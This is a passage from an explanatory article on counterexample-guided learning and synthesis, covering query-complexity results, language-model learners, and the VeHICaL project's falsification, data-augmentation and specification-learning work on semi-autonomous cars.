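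Some learners ask only whether a candidate is inductive, which means using the same condition for α and β. A counterexample is a step from a state inside the candidate to a state outside it. The candidate should either exclude the first state or include the second, but the oracle's answer does not show which. Feldman, Immerman and colleagues proved that learning from such pairs is harder than learning from labelled examples. They also constructed systems for which every such learner needs exponentially many queries. A simple version of PDR, a leading hardware verification algorithm, needs only polynomially many on these systems because it can use different conditions for α and β.

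One of their examples shows how PDR saves queries. An n-bit number starts at 0 and grows by an even amount at each step, and the tool must prove that its bits are never all 1. A separate setting determines which of the n bits is the lowest. Excluding the odd numbers one at a time takes exponentially many queries. The simple version of PDR turns each bad state into a general rule, such as "under this setting, this bit is 0", and finds the invariant in n² queries.

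Some invariants are easier to find. *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2020) gives an upper bound on the number of rounds if the invariant has a suitable short form and every state outside it that is one bit away from a state inside it can reach a bad state within a few steps. The bound comes from results in Angluin's line of research.

An unreliable oracle increases the number of queries needed. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (2026) concerns a learner that must find the correct order of n items by proposing complete rankings. If up to k counterexamples may be false, the worst-case expected number of queries grows at least as fast as both n log n and nk.

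### Language models as learners

A SAT-based learner returns only candidates that fit every example collected so far. A language model may return one that contradicts the examples in its prompt, so the same counterexample can be needed twice. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models learn regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Their oracle compares the model's candidate with the target pattern and returns strings that the candidate wrongly accepts or rejects.

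Liu and colleagues compared three set-ups. In the first, the model received only random labelled strings, and in the second, it received counterexamples. The third added reflection, in which the model explains what was wrong with its last attempt, and a repair loop, which checks each new candidate against the stored examples and returns it to the model if it fails. The hardest tasks had the most deeply nested repetition. "Extended" patterns also allow operators such as negation and intersection.

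| Set-up | Success on hardest simple patterns | Success on hardest extended patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

Counterexamples account for most of the improvement in both columns. Reflection and repair add the rest but use more tokens. Results also depend heavily on the model. With the full set-up, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the hardest simple patterns, compared with 38.1% for the open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

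The counterexamples in these tests were "clustered". If the candidate makes the same mistake on S2#run, S8#run and eight similar strings, the oracle returns the single pattern S[0-9]#run. On simple patterns, clustering raised the number of successful runs out of 21 from 10 to 18 with two levels of nested repetition, and from 11 to 16 with three. A cluster can stand for many labelled strings, so the teaching dimension, which counts individual strings, is a poor guide to how many clusters a learner needs.

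*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) also uses counterexamples to reduce the computation the oracle needs. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a function that estimates how far a state in a planning problem is from the goal. The function should let a planner reach the goal by always moving to a state with a lower estimate. If the checker finds a state where the planner could get stuck, it stops and returns that state, along with the estimates for it and its successors.

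Across ten planning domains, the loop needed an average of 3.4 candidates per run. The best earlier method generated a fixed 25, though it may not have needed them all, and kept the one that did best on the training problems. Evaluation time per domain fell from 206.25 CPU-hours to 10.75 minutes, largely because the checker could reject a bad candidate at its first failure. The checker passes a candidate on any training problem where it finds no failure within 30 seconds. Even so, the final functions worked as intended on almost all test problems, most of which were much larger.

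Other systems replace the verifier with random tests. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) uses a language model to write programs that predict how a continuous system changes, and checks them on randomly sampled steps. Query bounds that assume finite classes and exact oracles do not apply to this loop. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

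Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, do obtain a bound for language models, by treating the model as a source of probabilities. Their learner chooses an input, and the oracle returns the target's output. The learner treats programs as equivalent if they agree on a fixed random sample of inputs, and stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the remaining probability. If the target's group starts with probability p, at most ½, and every answer is certain to provide at least γ bits of information, the number of queries is at most

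⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1.

With p = 1/1,024 and γ = 1, the bound is ten queries, the same as for the thresholds. If the language model gives the target's group a probability of 1/8, the bound falls to three. The class of 101 sets is again a bad case. If all the sets are equally likely, the first answer may provide as little as about 0.014 bits, and the learner needs 100 queries to identify the empty set.

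The bound limits how long the search takes, but the learner can still return the wrong group. This happens if a wrong group fits every answer and started with a higher probability than the target's group. On CodeARC, a benchmark of Python functions, the method improved accuracy over a language-model agent by up to 22 percentage points and used up to 10.5 fewer examples, though it did not help with every model. Chan and Cotterell found that poorly calibrated probabilities from the language model limited the method's accuracy.

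## Counterexample-guided methods in VeHICaL

Jha and Seshia's theory deals with programs and sets of numbers. In VeHICaL, Seshia's group applied counterexample-guided methods to cars that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings. In that setting, neither the checker nor the learner meets the theorems' assumptions.

VeHICaL stands for Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems. The project studied machines that share control with a person, mainly cars and drones. Its aim was to design the automatic controller and the human interface together, with provable guarantees for the combination. On the project's page at CPS-VO (2018), a website for research on systems that combine computing with physical processes, Seshia lists four thrusts:

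- formal models of people and machines working together
- methods for learning, verification and control
- design and validation of sensors and human-machine interfaces
- experiments with semi-autonomous vehicles

The project's researchers worked at Berkeley, Caltech, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and, later, Princeton. The project was due to run from September 2016 to August 2021, but a later summary slide, *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues), gives August 2023 as the end date. Counterexamples were a small part of the work. The slides for the 2018 annual meeting, *VeHICaL* (Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), also cover safe motion around pedestrians, lane-change decisions and the effect of noise inside a car.

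### Finding crashes caused by a vision error

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) looked for situations in which a simulated car with automatic emergency braking would crash. Radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies pictures by whether they contain a vehicle. The specification is that the distance to a stationary car ahead always stays above zero.

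The initial speed ranges from 0 to 40 mph and the initial distance from 0 to 60 metres. Those two numbers are easy to search, but the camera can produce 256^1,800,000 different pictures. The method therefore analyses the car and the network separately:

1. Assume that the network is always right, and find the speeds and distances at which the car stops safely.
2. Do the same assuming that the network is always wrong.
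3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2. Only there, the method assumes, can the network's answer decide whether the car crashes.
4. Look for pictures from this "region of uncertainty" that the real network gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete car with those pictures and see whether it crashes.

Step 3 discards every combination that is safe under both extremes. This is reasonable for braking, where detecting the obstacle more often should only help. In other systems, a network that is right at some moments and wrong at others could cause a failure that occurs under neither extreme.

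In step 4, the search varies three numbers between 0 and 1 instead of individual pixels: the other car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. Software renders each combination as a picture of a desert highway. Dreossi and colleagues tested 1,000 combinations on AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and interpolated between the results to get a rough map of its errors. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results on 8.7% of 300 random pictures. The map showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

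A falsifier called Breach then simulated the complete system. It gives each run a score, which is positive if the run meets the specification and negative if it doesn't. The brightness was 0.2 in all these runs:

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Other car's position across the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 |
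| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 |

At 27 and 31 mph, moving the other car sideways was enough to prevent the crash, which suggests that the vision error caused it. Other errors were harmless. Inception-v3, a second classifier, missed a car 4.88 metres away, but the braking system uses radar at that distance.

Judging errors by their effect on the whole car also avoids the need for a formal definition of what a picture of a car looks like, which nobody has. For this reason, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole system.

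In OGIS terms, the five steps together form an oracle that answers a counterexample query. The candidate is the complete braking system, and the oracle returns either a run that ends in a crash or nothing. The procedure has no learner to repair the system, so an engineer must do it. Step 4 contains a small learning loop, in which the learner is the interpolation procedure and the oracle is the real network, which labels each picture in response to a membership query. The specification requires the map to agree with the network up to a chosen error rate.

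Dreossi and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the search on a simulated car that brakes for cows. The car's network classified 95% of validation images correctly. Most of the misclassified images they found caused the car to hit the cow.

Dreossi and colleagues write that for systems like these "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". Even if the search finds no crash, an untested run may still contain one. Jha and Seshia's counterexample query allows for such misses, but their theorems comparing kinds of counterexample do not. A proof of safety would need a verifier for both simplified versions of the car and a way to cover the whole region of uncertainty, which Dreossi and colleagues left to future work.

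### Turning a detector's errors into training data

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) paired the procedure that trains a network with an oracle that finds the network's errors. The network was squeezeDet, which draws boxes around the cars in a road image.

| Part of the loop | What plays the part |
|---|---|
| Candidate class | All networks with squeezeDet's architecture |
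| Learner | The training procedure |
| Oracle | An image generator, a method for choosing images, and a check of the network's boxes |
| Query | A counterexample query: an image that the current network gets wrong |
| Specification | Precision and recall of at least 0.75 on every image the generator can make |

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a car in the image, and recall is the share of cars in the image that the network finds. No image has more than three cars, so an image is a counterexample if the network misses even one. The generator combines 35 backgrounds with 36 car models and varies the cars' positions, the brightness and other properties. It places the cars itself, so every image has a correct label.

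The first network was trained on 1,500 generated images. Its average precision and recall were both about 98% on 750 other images. A random search through 10,000 images still found 103 counterexamples.

Dreossi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing counterexamples. They added 750 of each kind to the training set and tested the new networks on a mixture of other images that the first network had got wrong:

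| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred training images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from evenly spread (Halton) sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Cross-entropy sampling concentrates on areas where it has already found errors, so its counterexamples tend to resemble each other. Evenly spread sampling finds more varied counterexamples, and Dreossi and colleagues credit this variety for its better overall result. However, it took 92 seconds on average to find each counterexample, compared with 30 for random sampling. The comparison with ordinary augmentation is biased towards counterexamples, because the test images came from the same searches as the added ones.

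The choice of counterexample thus mattered in this experiment, as it does in Jha and Seshia's theory. However, the experiment measured accuracy after a fixed number of examples, while the theory compares what a learner can eventually identify.

The oracle can also use its earlier answers to guide its search. Dreossi and colleagues recorded the properties of each counterexample in an "error table", which showed, for example, that the network often failed on white Porsches and on narrow forest bridges. Searching near such patterns produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Adding only 250 images found this way gave 76.6% precision and 88.1% recall on the mixed test, close to the result for 750 random counterexamples. This fits the OGIS definition, in which the oracle's response may depend on the whole dialogue so far.

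In a further experiment, they ran the loop for three cycles with random sampling. In each cycle, they searched for images that defeated the best network so far, used half for training and kept half for testing. The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, for the best network after each cycle:

| Network | Original test | First set of errors | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | – | – |
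| After cycle 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | – |
| After cycle 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After cycle 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Each new search found images on which the latest network did badly. The third cycle fixed many of the newest errors, but the scores on the first two sets fell slightly. Both sets were held out from training, so the drop does not show that the network forgot images it had trained on. Still, the network is not guaranteed to get its training images right, because training reduces the average error over all of them and can leave some wrong.

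Unlike a SAT-based learner, a retrained network can repeat an old mistake, so the loop may never end, even if the class is finite. Perhaps no network of this design meets the specification. The teaching dimension does not bound the number of images this loop needs.

The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours. Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth after more than 50 hours and treated the growing difficulty as informal evidence that the network was improving. With random sampling, the time needed to find an error is inversely proportional to how common errors are. If the searches aimed for similar numbers of images, errors became at least eight times rarer over the three cycles. This estimate covers only images the generator can make, not photographs of real roads.

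VeHICaL researchers also used counterexamples to design controllers. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) build a simple model of a vision system's errors and synthesise a controller that should be safe despite them. If the controller is unsafe, they use new counterexamples to improve the model and synthesise another controller. In simulations of lane keeping and automatic braking, the method produced safe controllers. This is closer to ordinary program synthesis than retraining is, because the loop changes the controller and not the vision network.

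### VerifAI and Scenic

VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a software toolkit that combines these methods. The user supplies a simulator, the system to test, a model of its surroundings and a specification. VerifAI chooses situations, runs them in the simulator, scores the results and stores the failures in an error table. The user can then examine the failures or add them to a training set.

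Scenic is a programming language for describing a system's surroundings. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. One program recreates a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit a self-driving car going straight. Stopped traffic had blocked both cars' view. The program places one stopped car up to half a metre to either side of a chosen spot and a second 5 to 8 metres behind the first. Dreossi and colleagues could run many variations to work out how early a warning from a "smart" intersection would have to arrive to prevent the crash.

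VerifAI can choose scenes independently of earlier results, or it can use the scores to steer towards failures. In one test, a car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The steered search found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed.

The same search can also find designs that work. Dreossi and colleagues used it to choose training settings for a controller that drives a car up a steep hill. They reversed the specification's scoring so that reaching the top counted as a failure. The falsifier then returned settings whose controllers had reached the top, though only in the simulations it ran.

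Both tools are open source. *CPS*, an overview of the project by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, describes work with the motoring organisation AAA and the electronics company LG on testing self-driving cars at the GoMentum test site. The summary slide that gives the 2023 end date also mentions industrial case studies and links to commercial simulators.

### Learning a specification from a person

All these loops start with a specification. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Susmit Jha (the theory's first author) and colleagues consider a robot that has to infer one by watching a person.

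In the example, a robot moves on a grid. It starts with the rule that it must reach a yellow charging square without touching red lava. It must still learn that after stepping on blue water, it has to dry off on a brown square before charging. A human operator gives five demonstrations, and the robot considers 930 possible rules.

For each rule, let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy it and q the probability that random movements would. The learner ignores rules with p < q and chooses the one with the highest value of

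p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If every demonstration satisfies a rule, the score is ln(1/q), so stricter rules score higher. A rule that random movements satisfy half the time scores 0.69, and one that they satisfy a tenth of the time scores 2.30. The learner also tolerates mistakes by the demonstrator. A rule that only four of the five demonstrations satisfy scores higher still, at 3.19, if random movements satisfy it 1% of the time.

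Calculating q is the slow part. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule scores at least as high, so the learner can skip the weaker one. The learner calculated q for only 172 of the 930 rules. The search took about 95 seconds and found the correct rule.

The person supplies examples but does not answer queries about the robot's guesses. No oracle can reject a wrong rule, and the robot may choose one that contradicts a demonstration. Each calculation of q is a kind of query, but it only provides information about the grid, not about what the person wants. The robot learns from a fixed set of noisy positive examples, outside the counterexample loop that Jha and Seshia analysed.

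### Evidence that the theory influenced the project

In the 2017 journal version of the theory, Jha and Seshia acknowledge VeHICaL's lead grant, CNS-1545126. But they posted the first version in May 2015, sixteen months before the project began, so the grant cannot have paid for the original work. The theory is missing from the publication list on VeHICaL's website, but this is weak evidence against a connection because the list is described there as partial.

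Citations are more informative. The authors of all five works below acknowledge the same grant:

| Work | Cites the theory? | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional falsification (Dreossi and colleagues) | No | – |
| Data augmentation (Dreossi and colleagues) | Yes | To describe the method as a form of OGIS |
| Learning specifications (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues) | No | – |
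| VerifAI (Dreossi and colleagues) | No | – |
| *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia and colleagues) | Yes | To propose a way of building learned components |

Neither citation relies on a theorem. In the data augmentation paper, the citation comes in the conclusion, where Dreossi and colleagues describe their loop as an instance of CEGIS, with the neural network as the program, and describe CEGIS as a special case of OGIS. They then suggest trying oracles that answer other kinds of query. They use the framework to classify their method and suggest further research, but not to justify the design or predict the results.

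The theory has a larger place in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out five principles for building AI systems that provably meet their specifications. In the July 2016 original, Seshia and colleagues mention formal inductive synthesis only briefly, as a promising aid to verification. By October 2017, they had made it part of the fifth principle, as a way to build learned components that are correct by construction. They describe the learner, the oracle and the queries, and note that the oracle is often a falsifier. Formal inductive synthesis was still part of the fifth principle in the 2020 version, according to the summary in *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021).

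However, Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach can guarantee the correctness of self-driving cars, the technology at the centre of VeHICaL. Verification is usually undecidable for such systems, and nobody can fully model the surrounding traffic. Seshia and colleagues recommend also checking the car while it runs, with a simpler, formally verified controller ready to take over.

The resemblance between VeHICaL's loops and the theory is not strong evidence that the theory influenced them either. CEGIS dates from 2006, and Seshia helped develop it, so the group could have built the same loops without the general theory.
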